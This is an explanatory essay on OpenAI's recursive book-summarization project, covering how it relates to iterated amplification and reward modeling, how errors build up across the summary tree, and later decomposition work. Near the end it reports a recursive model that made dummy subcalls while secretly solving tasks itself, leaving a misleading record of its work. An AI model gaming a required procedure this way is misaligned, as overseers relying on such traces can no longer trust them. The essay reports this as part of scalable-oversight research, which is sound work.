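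The argument concerns how much data is needed to train the model on each kind of task. It does not guarantee equal quality at every length, and mistakes can pass through more levels in a taller tree. But decomposition is interesting for oversight because of this scaling. A method that needs more human work as the task grows will fail on tasks too large for any person to review whole, even if it needed little work on small examples.

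### Comparisons against demonstrations

Wu and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning improved the model more than the same effort spent on additional demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues had found that human feedback greatly improved summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their model trained with human feedback to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. But the larger model had imitated summaries taken from Reddit, many of which were poor. A fair test required the same trained labelers to supply both the demonstrations and the comparisons.

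The researchers ran this test on the first leaves with a 6-billion-parameter model, much smaller than their main model of 175 billion. They trained three versions by behavioral cloning, on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. They then gave the first two versions a single round of reinforcement learning each, using about as many comparisons as that version had demonstrations. Each result could then be compared with a version trained only by cloning on about the same total number of labels.

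The time estimates below assume 6.5 minutes for a demonstration and 1.8 minutes for a comparison, the averages that Wu and colleagues report for leaf tasks.

| Total labels | Behavioral cloning alone | With reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 10,000 demonstrations, about 1,080 hours | 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, about 690 hours | About equal |
| About 20,000 | 20,000 demonstrations, about 2,170 hours | 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, about 1,380 hours | Reinforcement learning significantly better |

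Comparisons were faster than demonstrations largely because labelers made several comparisons after reading a passage once. A labeler needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage with its context, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. A single comparison would thus take 4 minutes, only about 40% less than a demonstration. Making three comparisons per passage lowers the expected average to 2.3 minutes each, and the actual average was 1.8.

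This result is surprising because a comparison has only two possible answers and so provides at most one bit of information, whereas a written summary can provide thousands. Stiennon and colleagues' criticism of imitation suggests why comparisons can still be more useful. Behavioral cloning rewards a model for predicting the labeler's exact words, so it does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym. It also teaches the model to reproduce weak demonstrations along with good ones. In a comparison, the labeler judges summaries the model wrote and can mark down an invented fact while ignoring a synonym.

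Demonstrations still had to come first. Each additional demonstration helped less, and comparisons became clearly more efficient only after the model had learned from roughly 10,000 demonstrations. The experiment also covers only the easiest level of the tree, and it counts only labelers' time, leaving out the extra computation and engineering that reinforcement learning requires. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) examines how to divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and preference data for models below 10 billion parameters. It makes a similar simplification by treating the labor of researchers and engineers as equal for both methods.

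### Iterated amplification or recursive reward modeling

Wu and colleagues describe their project both as iterated amplification, with a fixed decomposition and training that starts at the leaves, and as recursive reward modeling, in which the lower-level summaries help the evaluator. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), co-written by Leike and Wu, lists the book model as its first example of work based on recursive reward modeling.

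The two proposals overlap, and Leike and colleagues regarded theirs as an instance of iterated amplification. Both can use a reward model, since Christiano and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that the amplified person could supply a reward function instead of answers to imitate. Leike pointed out a clearer difference in the discussion below Vika's post, which is that recursive reward modeling splits up only the evaluation. For example, one agent writes a plan on its own, and another points out the plan's greatest weakness so that a person can take it into account when judging the plan.

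Applied to books, this would mean that a model reads a whole novel and summarizes it in one go, and a labeler uses chapter summaries to check the result. In OpenAI's project, the model needed the lower-level summaries as much as the labeler did, because they were its only access to most of the book. The labelers judged a summary only against those lower-level summaries, so these replaced the novel instead of helping anyone evaluate a summary of it. The project split up the task itself, and in this respect it belongs with iterated amplification.

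Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes several versions of amplification by how the model learns from the person it helps. He writes Amp(M) for a person who answers a question with access to the model M.

| Version | What M learns to do | Closest part of the book project |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Give the answer that Amp(M) would give | Behavioral cloning on composition tasks |
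| Approval-based amplification | Give the answer that Amp(M) approves of most | Reinforcement learning on composition tasks, one summary at a time |
| Recursive reward modeling | Maximize a reward learned from Amp(M), possibly over a long series of actions | The use of a reward model trained on labelers' comparisons |

Hubinger's approval signal covers a single step, so training does not reward M for giving a worse answer now to gain approval later. In his account of recursive reward modeling, the reward can depend on a longer course of action, which lets M learn long-term strategies but makes its behavior harder to check. OpenAI's model received a separate reward for each summary, so its training is closer to the approval-based version, even though the reward came from a learned reward model.

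The match is imperfect because M, in Hubinger's versions, learns to answer the original question directly, without the help that the person had. The book model received the same lower-level summaries as the labeler, so it learned to do the labeler's step in the tree but did not learn to work without those summaries.

The most accurate description is therefore iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition, in which the model was trained first to imitate people who had its help and then to get their approval. This change matters for the safety argument. Hubinger points out that imitative amplification would ideally approximate a huge tree of people consulting one another, so one can judge its safety by asking how such a group would behave. With approval, the tree also contains models, each trained to get the approval of the part of the tree below it, where a person judges its answers with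 another model's help. These models may produce good answers that no person would have thought of, or answers that are merely convincing. Hubinger considers alignment much harder to guarantee in this case. Christiano and colleagues' hope that the trained model would approximate a large team of people thus fits the book project's training on demonstrations better than the reinforcement learning that produced its best models.

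## How good the book summaries were and how errors built up

During training, labelers judged one task at a time, and for much of the project they saw only the openings of novels. To evaluate the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues needed judges who had read the entire books.

### Forty books from 2020

OpenAI chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. These books are newer than GPT-3's training data, so the model had never seen them. Two labelers read each book and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7, separately for accuracy, coverage, coherence and abstraction. Labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model summaries were better.

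The researchers compared three models at each of two sizes, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters: one trained by behavioral cloning on the full tree, one by reinforcement learning on the first subtree, and one by reinforcement learning on the full tree. Each model wrote three summaries of each of the 40 books. For the cloned models, the researchers also tried several temperatures (a setting that controls how random the word choice is) and reported the one that worked best on those books. This may have slightly inflated the cloned models' results, but the researchers preferred that to understating their baseline.

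Over 5% of the best 175B model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. The model wrote three summaries for each of 40 books, so about 6 of the 120 summaries received a 6 and about 18 received a 5. OpenAI puts the average human-written summary at about 6, so roughly one in twenty of the model's summaries was as good as that. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

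Reinforcement learning was significantly better than behavioral cloning at 175 billion parameters, but the improvement was smaller at 6 billion. The models trained with reinforcement learning had also learned from much more data, so this comparison does not settle which kind of label is more useful. Only the separate experiment on leaf tasks tested that.

Wu and colleagues printed an example for each score from 2 to 6. They picked each book at random from those where the 175B model trained on the first subtree received that score, so the third column below illustrates the scale, not the model's average.

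| Book | Best human summary | Reinforcement learning | Behavioral cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In an Instant* | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| *Transcendent Kingdom* | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| *The Vanishing Half* | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| *Big Summer* | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| *Dear Edward* | 6.7 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

*Dear Edward* is about Edward, a boy who is the only survivor of a plane crash. The summary rated 6 covers the crash, his new life with his aunt and uncle, and his decision to give away money he receives. But it also says that a man named Mark writes to Edward about his will, which looks like a mistake, because according to the labeler's summary Mark was a passenger on the plane and his brother passed on the money. The cloned model's summary mostly repeats a single sentence about why Edward is famous.

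The summary rated 2 has a more serious problem. The narrator of *In an Instant*, Finn, dies in a car crash and watches over her family and her friend Mo as a ghost. In the model's summary, Mo dies in the crash but attends a wedding in the last paragraph. Labelers gave this summary 1.5 for accuracy but 4.5 for abstraction. The crash and the wedding are far apart in the book, so the model probably summarized them in different branches of the tree, then kept both Mo's death and her attendance at the wedding when it combined those branches.

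Confusion between characters was also the first item on the labelers' list of problems, which Wu and colleagues put roughly in order of frequency and severity. The model credited people with other people's actions, got relationships wrong, and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or even of the author. It also often missed the main point, as in a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned the presidency. Summaries tended to list events instead of describing a development, and they gave too much space to the early parts of a book. Flashbacks and scene changes also caused trouble. The six nonfiction books in the test had the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th highest average ratings, which suggests that nonfiction was easier, though the researchers do not consider this strong evidence.

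Because the books were new, the model could not recite a memorized plot, but it could still draw on related knowledge. One of the 40 books was a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, and the model added characters from the trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. The researchers also gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the characters renamed. The model still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort, even though that character now had a different name.

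### BookSum and NarrativeQA

The researchers also used two existing benchmarks. One of them, BookSum, contains books with human-written reference summaries. Its main measure, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with the reference, while BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings. The final summaries were much shorter than the references, so the researchers joined the summaries from one level below the root and submitted those instead.

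The 175B models had the best results on BookSum at the time. The one trained on the first subtree scored 43.2 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with the reference summary. The best earlier system, a fine-tuned T5 model, scored 39.5. An extractive oracle, which uses the reference summary to pick sentences from the book, scored 46.6. On BERTScore, the 175B models scored more than twice as high as the oracle.

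NarrativeQA tests whether a system can answer questions about books and movie scripts. The researchers gave their summaries to UnifiedQA, a separate question-answering model, in place of the original text. OpenAI first announced this as a state-of-the-art result, then corrected the claim after learning of earlier work that had done better. UnifiedQA scored 21.0 on ROUGE-L with the main model's summaries, while a 2020 system that retrieves relevant passages from the text had reached 32.0. OpenAI now calls the results competitive in its announcement but kept the old wording in the paper's abstract.

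The bigger problem with NarrativeQA is that GPT-3 answered its questions very well without any summary. The questions come from Wikipedia plot summaries, so a model that has learned about a book from the internet may not need to read it. UnifiedQA was therefore a safer choice, but a fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote the summaries it received and could have included facts it remembered.

BookSum's books may also have been in GPT-3's training data. Wu and colleagues could not rule this out, though they looked through the summary trees and thought the summaries mostly followed the text. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 classics, once from the full text and once from only the title and author. The two models then judged which summaries were more complete. The full text usually gave better summaries, but for some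 books, including *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the summaries from memory were sometimes judged far more complete. A good score on a famous book is therefore weak evidence that a system can read a long text, and the ratings for the 40 new books deserve more weight than either benchmark.

### Comparisons the researchers did not make

The only baselines in the full-book evaluation were human summaries and behavioral cloning. Without an end-to-end model, the results cannot show how much decomposition lowered the summaries' quality. A rating of 3 might reflect GPT-3's weak reading comprehension, the loss of information between levels, or both. Comparing decomposition with end-to-end summarization became easy only with later models that had much longer context windows.

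The evaluation also didn't test the amplification step. The project assumes that a labeler who has read the lower-level summaries can judge a higher-level one well enough to train the model. Wu and colleagues could have checked this on the same 40 books by having a second group of labelers read only the height-2 summaries of each book and choose between pairs of final summaries. If these labelers had agreed with the people who read the book about as often as those readers agreed with each other, nearly 80% of the time, it would have shown that labelers could judge final summaries without reading the book. Most of the work was already done, since people had read all the books and rated the summaries.

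Full-book summaries scored significantly lower than any of the individual tasks in the tree. A labeler on a composition task judges only the last step, so labelers could be satisfied with every step and readers of the book could still find the final summary poor.

### Judging a summary against its direct input

OpenAI told labelers to judge a summary of summaries only against the lower-level summaries it was based on, so a mistake in one of those became part of the standard for judging it.

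Suppose a leaf summary says that the butler stole the ring, when in the book he found it. The model then writes two height-1 summaries, one repeating that he stole it and the other saying that he found it, perhaps because the model guessed correctly from later events. Under the instructions, only the first is accurate, so the labeler prefers it, and the reward model learns from that choice. Training at the higher levels thus rewards faithfulness to the input, including its mistakes. It can also discourage a correction, unless another summary in the same input gives the labeler a reason to accept it.

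Wu and colleagues would have preferred to define the task differently, with the labeler at every level judging how well a summary represents the corresponding part of the book. The lower-level summaries would serve as an aid, and the labeler or the model could go back to the original text when those summaries were confusing or contradicted each other. A reward model for the final summary would then predict how well it summarized the whole book. In the system they built, the reward model predicted only how well the last step had condensed its few inputs. The researchers thought the alternative might have reduced the build-up of errors, especially if the model could also answer questions about the book.

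They gave three reasons for starting with the simpler version: the models' context windows were short, the alternative would have complicated their software, and the labelers' task would have become somewhat harder. The short context window was a serious obstacle, since a height-1 task already filled most of the 2,048 tokens. The extra work for labelers might have been modest. Based on their average times, looking up one passage would have added about a fifth to the time for a composition task. But labelers would still have had to notice that something needed checking, and they would have had no reason to look up a false statement that fit the rest of the story.

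Ou and Lapata (2025) later tested one part of this idea in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. They used Llama 3.1 models to summarize 194 recent books and 151 sets of court documents, each over 100,000 tokens long. Some versions merged summaries in the usual way, without access to the source. Others added passages from the original document at the higher levels, or used such passages in place of the lower-level summaries.

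The most consistently successful version kept the summaries and added important sentences from the source. Results for faithfulness to the original text were less clear. With the smaller model, adding passages next to the summaries barely improved scores on the measures that compare a summary with its source. Replacing the summaries with passages raised one of these scores by about 10 points on books. Such measures naturally favor systems that work directly from source text, and Ou and Lapata used only automatic scores. Their experiment supports giving the model access to the source at higher levels, but it did not involve labelers, so it doesn't show whether they would judge better with the same access.

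### The poison at Juliet's grave

Panofind quotes the mistaken sentence in OpenAI's summary of *Romeo and Juliet* as "Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave". In the play, Romeo believes Juliet is already dead and buys the poison to kill himself.

The sentence in the final summary, which mentions the poison, the grave and Juliet, probably comes from the end of the scene in which Romeo buys the poison. He speaks to the poison as if it were a companion, asking it to "go with me / To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee", but does not say in these lines who will drink it. A reader who has followed the story knows, but a model given the lines in a passage of about 350 words, with short summaries of earlier passages, could connect the three elements in the wrong way.

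If the leaf summary already had the mistake, a height-1 summary that repeated it was accurate by the labelers' standard. If the leaf summary said only that Romeo would use the poison at Juliet's grave, a higher level may have added the wrong victim. In both cases the model could have corrected the mistake later, because Romeo drinks the poison in the final scene and Juliet kills herself with a dagger, but the mistake stayed in the final summary. One passage is about 1.4% of the play's 72 passages, but the mistaken sentence is 9 of the final summary's 116 words, or about 8%.

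A second mistake in the same summary seems to have a similar cause. According to Panofind, the summary says that Capulet invites Romeo and "his love, Juliet" to a feast, and later that Romeo sees Juliet there and falls in love with her. In the play, the guest list names Rosaline, whom Romeo loves at that point, and Romeo goes to the feast uninvited. The model appears to have replaced Rosaline with Juliet, whom Romeo loves for the rest of the play. Labelers reported this kind of confusion most often.

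Both mistakes are surprising because GPT-3 had learned about the play in its original training. They also somewhat support the researchers' view that the summaries mainly followed the text in the tree, since summaries based on that training would probably have got the deaths right.

### How losses add up over four levels

An average book has four levels of summaries, from height 0 to height 3. Suppose that at each level the model keeps a certain important fact with probability 0.8, independently of the other levels. The chance that the fact reaches the final summary is

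0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

The 0.8 is illustrative, since Wu and colleagues did not measure how often facts survived a level. But the calculation shows that a tall tree needs very reliable summarizing at every level. At 0.9 per level, the fact reaches the final summary 66% of the time, and at 0.95, 81% of the time. For the fact to have a 90% chance of reaching the final summary, each level would have to keep it more than 97% of the time.

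New mistakes accumulate in the same way. If each of four levels has a 5% chance of distorting a statement and no later level corrects the error, the statement is wrong in the final summary 19% of the time. A labeler who checks only one level would find the statement correct 95% of the time and might reasonably consider the model reliable.

The assumption of independence is too simple for real books. A main character's death affects many later scenes, so the model gets several chances to include it, and it is more likely to reach the final summary than the calculation implies. A small clue that appears once may be lost at the first level. The model should also leave out most facts because the final summary is so short, and dropping a statement removes any error in it. The calculation therefore applies to information that belongs in the final summary, and it helps explain how a system that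 does well on each step can still miss the essence of a book.

*ConCise* (2026), which presents a method for answering questions over several rounds of document searches, expresses the problem in terms of information theory. Applied to the book tree, the argument starts with the facts in one passage, Z, and the summaries S₀, S₁, S₂ and S₃ on the path from that passage to the final summary. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the facts in Z can reach the final summary only along this path, then

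I(Z; S₃) ≤ I(Z; S₂) ≤ I(Z; S₁) ≤ I(Z; S₀).

When a leaf summary or any later summary leaves out a detail of the passage, the summaries above it cannot recover that detail. A better model at the top can only make better use of what remains.

The condition is important because facts in a novel can reach a summary by other routes. The author may mention an event again 50 pages later, a neighboring summary may contain it, or the model may know it from its earlier training. When the labelers in the preferred version went back to the original text, they would have been deliberately opening another such route. *ConCise* instead avoids repeated compression by adding each round's conclusions to a list and never rewriting them. For an average book, such a list would hold 200 leaf summaries of up to 128 tokens each, or up to 25,600 tokens, over 12 times what GPT-3 could read at once. The system therefore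 had to compress its summaries again, so some cumulative loss was unavoidable.

### A model that changes its own inputs

Errors also arise because each new version of the model trains on summaries by an older version but then has to work from its own. Wu and colleagues call this mismatch auto-induced distributional shift.

For example, an older version of the model might name the characters in almost every sentence, while the new version uses more pronouns. If the new version learned height-1 tasks from the older version's summaries, it has had little practice with ambiguous pronouns. It may assign actions to the wrong people, and its height-1 summaries will then be unusual inputs for height 2. Leaf tasks are less affected by this problem, because their main text comes from the book and only the previous context changes.

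Another round of training doesn't remove the problem, because it produces a new version of the model with its own way of writing. The 2018 experiments ran all parts of training at once to keep up with such changes, but the book project worked in rounds. For reinforcement learning on the full tree, the researchers generated the trees in advance and sometimes used trees from older models. Each composition task received fresh summaries from the level directly below, but the model had often written these from older material.

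Ratings at height 1 improved after more training on leaf tasks, but this is not clear evidence of this effect, since better leaf summaries would raise those ratings even without a shift. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by giving one model inputs of equal quality from several model versions and comparing its summaries. They suggest generating trees during training and updating the reward model with new comparisons as possible remedies, but they tested neither.

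### Why training on the full tree did not help

Models trained on the full tree did about as well on the 40 books as models trained only on the first subtree, and so never on tasks above height 1. The benchmark results for the 175B models are similar. Training on tasks near the root is the obvious remedy if errors build up toward it, and Wu and colleagues also hoped that more reinforcement learning there would make the final summaries less like lists of events.

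| Measure | First subtree | Full tree |
|---|---|---|
| BookSum, ROUGE-1 | 43.19 | 41.51 |
| BookSum, ROUGE-2 | 10.63 | 10.46 |
| BookSum, ROUGE-L | 17.10 | 16.88 |
| BookSum, BERTScore | 0.178 | 0.182 |
| NarrativeQA, ROUGE-L | 21.55 | 21.03 |

The last 175B model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers saw this in the ratings for individual tasks and chose the earlier model for their main results before they ran the evaluation on whole books. The full-tree figures above therefore come from the better model, which still did not improve on training with the first subtree.

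The first-subtree models performed well, which supports the hope that summarizing longer books requires little extra human data. It also means that the human judgments added at the higher levels, where labelers relied most on the model's help, brought no measurable benefit. The researchers give several possible reasons for this.

One possible explanation is poor tuning. Each 175B run was expensive, so the researchers did little tuning and chose the learning rates only roughly. It is plausible that settings such as the learning rate were wrong for the full tree. But the model trained on the first subtree was also a 175B model, and it did well. Poor tuning explains the difference only if the full tree was more sensitive to the settings, and showing that would take more experiments.

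A second explanation is that labelers had poorer material to work from when they compared two candidates higher in the tree, because summaries get worse toward the top. The researchers found that labelers agreed with each other less often when they considered the input less coherent. A reward model trained on such noisy judgments may favor the wrong summaries. This explanation has the most direct evidence, although the researchers did not show that the loss of agreement was large enough to cancel the benefits of training. They had also waited to move up the tree until the lower-level summaries looked good enough, which should have limited the problem.

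Noisy labels are a particular concern for iterated amplification. The method relies on a person and a model together doing at least modestly better than the model alone. If the model's help is poor enough to confuse the person, their combined judgment may not be worth learning from. More labels would average out some random disagreement, but they would not correct an error that the input leads every labeler to make.

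The third explanation is that the researchers sampled too few leaf tasks during reinforcement learning. Only about a third of the tasks were leaf tasks (height 0), but about nine tenths of the summaries in an average tree are at that level. Wu and colleagues found that their best full-tree model was worse at the lower levels than their best first-subtree model, but better at the higher ones. Both models did about equally well on whole books, so the gains and losses seem to have roughly canceled out. This fits the lack of improvement well, but it does not by itself explain why the last full-tree model was worse than an earlier full-tree model, unless the loss at the lower levels kept growing.

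These explanations could all be partly right, and distributional shift may have added to each effect. The researchers chose their curriculum and sampling method ad hoc and did not vary one factor at a time, so they left the question open.

### What the researchers would have changed

Wu and colleagues list only two mistakes, both from the early phases. The leaf passages were too long, and the labelers had seen more of the book than the model had. Both may have contributed to errors in the leaf summaries, which all later summaries build on.

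Halving the length of the passages would have given an average book about 400 leaf tasks instead of 200. With ten summaries in each height-1 group and eight in each height-2 group, the model would have written 40 height-1 summaries and five height-2 summaries. The root could still have joined those five, so an average book would not have needed another level. Shorter passages would have made individual judgments easier, but they would also have given the model less of the surrounding scene and made cases like the poison speech harder to understand.

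The second mistake also affected the reward model. Labelers usually compared two summaries with the same previous context, but for some time the reward model received them with different previous contexts. It therefore had to predict preferences from information that did not match what the labelers saw. The researchers concluded that they should probably have given people and models the same task from the start.

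The researchers also tried to teach the reward model about errors more directly. Labelers highlighted the parts of a summary that were inaccurate, incoherent or poor in coverage, and the researchers trained a model on these highlights before turning it into a reward model. This did not help, but they described the attempt as very exploratory and remained interested in the approach.

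## A fixed division of the task instead of questions chosen by a person or model

OpenAI's book project left out the part of iterated amplification in which a person asks copies of the model questions. When the model reached Romeo's speech to the poison, for example, it had no way to ask whom the poison was for. In iterated amplification, a person at that point could have asked a copy of the model what happened in the previous scene, read the answer, and then asked another question.

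### What the program decided

The general procedure of Wu and colleagues has two operations, Decompose and Respond, and the book model learned only Respond. In the full proposal for iterated amplification, a person decides whether to split a task, which question would help most, what to ask next given the answer, and when to stop. In the book experiment, a program determined all of this from the length of the text. Labelers therefore neither chose nor judged subquestions in any of the roughly 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons.

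The 2018 puzzles tested task division more than the book project did. Both used a hand-coded rule, but in the puzzles the model H' had to learn to reproduce the rule's choice of subquestions, which sometimes depended on earlier answers. The book project applied its rule directly.

One advantage of a fixed split is that the model reads every passage of the book. A model that chooses its own questions can skip an important chapter or choose misleading questions, and the person relying on its answers may not notice. The book results provide no evidence about how often this would happen.

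### Losses that better questions could repair

Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the local context and summarized it as a request for "her hand in marriage".

In a discussion of the paper, Christiano described the kind of split he thought good summaries would eventually need. If a character appears in chapter 2 but not in the summary of chapter 1, the model should be able to ask who the character is, and a model that has read chapter 1 should answer. The book system's previous context cannot replace such questions, because the model summarized chapter 1 before anything in chapter 2 had shown which details would be needed.

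The same remedy would work for the request for a hand if the model generated a question, and one about where the scene takes place would probably be enough. But the model had already found a plausible reading, so it may have had no indication that anything was missing. A model that chooses questions has to detect its own uncertainty, which is a separate skill from answering questions.

The fixed procedure has more trouble with clues that matter only later. Suppose a mystery mentions in chapter 3 that the gardener wears gloves in summer, and chapter 30 reveals that he burned his hands in the fire he set. The summary of chapter 3 will reasonably leave out the gloves. If the model could choose its own questions, it could ask at chapter 30 whether anything earlier pointed to the gardener, and copies of the model could reread the passages in which he appears. They would need the book itself, since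 no summary mentions the gloves. The fixed procedure reads each passage only once, before the solution is known.

Wu and colleagues were least hopeful about capturing feelings that build up over many chapters. Small details may imply growing love or resentment, but each can be too minor for a chapter summary even when the theme is prominent in the whole book. A model could ask how one character treats another in every passage. At 20 tokens per answer, 200 passages would produce 4,000 tokens, about twice what GPT-3 could read at once. The answers would need summarizing too, but these summaries would focus on the theme.

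Knowing which theme to ask about is difficult when no single passage suggests it. Some effects may also come only from several passages together, so the correct answer about each passage alone would be that nothing notable happened. Christiano likewise expected that many problems would not split up cleanly.

### Putting a question through the whole tree

In one simple variation, Wu and colleagues kept the program's division of the text and the trained summarization model but added a question to the prompt at every step. The model had to answer the question from the text it was given or, if it found no answer there, summarize the relevant information.

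The researchers ran this on 100 questions from NarrativeQA and judged the final outputs themselves. They found 29 questions correctly answerable from those outputs and another 8 partly answerable or open to a correct inference. For the plain final summaries, the counts were 10 and 12. Many of the benchmark's texts seemed to belong to the wrong book, so even a perfect system would have scored well below 100.

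The sample is small, but the difference between 29 and 10 is unlikely to be chance. Since neither the model nor the way the text was divided changed, the improvement came from telling the model what to look for. This supports part of Christiano's remedy. The rest went untested, because the question came from the benchmark and every passage received the same one, whether or not it was relevant.

The method also required a lot of computation, since each new question needs a new tree of summaries. An average novel takes 224 summaries, so 30 questions would take about 6,700. A model that could choose where in the book to send each question would need far fewer.

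### Ought's experiments with people

Wu and colleagues considered it an open question how many natural tasks can be split up at all. They cited experiments by the research organization Ought on factored cognition, in which a group of people solves a hard problem while each member sees only a small part of it. The experiments used no machine learning.

Ought (2018) reported on seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI and similar organizations. In most sessions, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Participants chose the subquestions themselves and usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought found factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and thought participants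 could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also suspected that the short time limit had made the work harder than necessary, and planned to replace it with limits on how much text people could read and write.

In another experiment that autumn, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles in ten-minute turns, each leaving notes and code for the next. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so many puzzles may have received too little time. Players were also inexperienced at working this way, and some could not have solved the puzzles alone.

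The longest chain is more informative than the overall success rate. It had 41 players, and a one-line bug remained until the end because it was hard to find in ten minutes in such a large and complex problem. Splitting the work made each player's contribution small, but it also meant that nobody had enough context to check the whole.

In a later experiment, *Evaluating arguments one step at a time* (Ought, 2020), participants judged arguments instead of solving problems. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a small tree of supporting subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against them. Each judge saw one step of the tree and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence shown. The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

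| What the judges saw | Accuracy | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.55 | 8% |
| The claim with quotations | 0.65 | 36% |
| Subclaims with quotations, one step per judge | 0.69 | 42% |

In the last version, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. That is promising for oversight, where wrongly approving a bad answer is often the worse mistake. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each row. Another reasonable rule gave the deepest trees an accuracy of 0.59. The results therefore do not establish that the deeper trees were better than the shallower ones.

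The mistakes resemble those in the book summaries. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. Quotations calling them "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. The evidence that they were older was scattered through the review and would not fit into one short quotation. In another case, a whole paragraph showed that the critic liked a film, but no single sentence did. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases.

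Because the experts who built these trees had read the entire review, the experiment tested people's ability to judge pieces more than their ability to choose pieces without having seen the whole. Amplification requires people to choose pieces this way for very large tasks. Ought may also have made the pieces too small. A forum post, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, argues that Ought chose to use pieces that people can finish quickly and that amplification does not require this.

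### A model that learned to split questions

By 2020, researchers had also trained a model to split questions into simpler ones, on a much narrower task. *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (Perez, Lewis et al., 2020) used HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. One example asks what profession H. L. Mencken and Albert Camus had in common, which is easier to answer after asking about each man separately.

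The researchers had no human examples of good splits, so they collected about 10 million simple questions, mostly from the web, and matched each hard question with two simple ones that resembled it but not each other. Because these pairs were often poor, the model learned to translate between hard questions and pairs of simple ones instead of copying the matches. Translation systems can learn in a similar way from texts in two languages that aren't translations of each other. One model then answered the subquestions, and another combined the results.

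The learned splits raised F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 77.0 to 80.1. On two harder versions of the benchmark, F1 rose from 65.2 to 76.2 and from 67.1 to 77.1. The learned splits worked about as well as those from an earlier system that relied on human examples and hand-written rules.

The subquestions seem to have helped mainly as a way to search. Giving the last model only the sentences that contained the subanswers worked just as well (80.2), while giving it only the subquestions did not help (76.9). Questions that compare two things gained 6.3 points, but "bridge" questions, which require finding an intermediate fact first, gained only 1.6, probably because the model wrote both subquestions before seeing an answer to either. The experiment therefore used learned questions, but with no dialogue and only one level of splitting.

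### Recursive Language Models

Language models can now choose their own splits on much larger tasks. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long input as a variable in a programming environment instead of giving it to the model directly. At first, the model receives only basic information, such as the length of the text and its first few words. It then writes code to look at parts of the text, split it, and call a language model on any of the pieces. The results go into other variables, which the model can inspect before deciding what to do next. The process ends when the model stores its answer in a final variable.

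This is close to the general procedure of 2021, with a model controlling both operations. The model can split a novel at its chapters, search for a name, or return to an earlier passage after reading a later one. The table shows results with OpenAI's GPT-5 controlling the process and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls. Repeated summarizing, in the third column, is the method most similar to the book system.

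| Task | GPT-5 alone | Repeated summarizing | Code without model calls | One level of calls | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code (CodeQA) | 24.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions over 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus) | 0.0 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Classifying and counting entries (OOLONG) | 44.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Finding matching pairs of entries (OOLONG-Pairs) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

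Repeated summarizing did reasonably well when a few documents contained the answer, but it failed on the pairs task, where almost any entry may matter in combination with another. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because an even smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries. On the first two tasks, most of the improvement over GPT-5 alone came from being able to search the text with code. Splitting the task into model calls mattered more on the last two.

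A model can also choose a bad split. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive model, but its success rate fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When the researchers added hints on how to split the problems, these rates rose to 32.0% and 46.0%, and the overall rate to 65.6%. The model could handle the pieces but often failed to divide the problem well. On OOLONG, the first split a model tried also mattered for its final score, although models often recovered from a bad one.

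Sometimes the model avoids splitting the task. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports that a recursive model often solved tasks by writing Python instead. When the researchers required every block of code to call another model, it made dummy calls and kept solving the task itself. They had to remove most of Python's functions to make the model do the real work through the calls. A record of subquestions therefore doesn't prove that the answer depends on them, so checking the parts may not be enough to check the answer.

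### Training the model to choose the split

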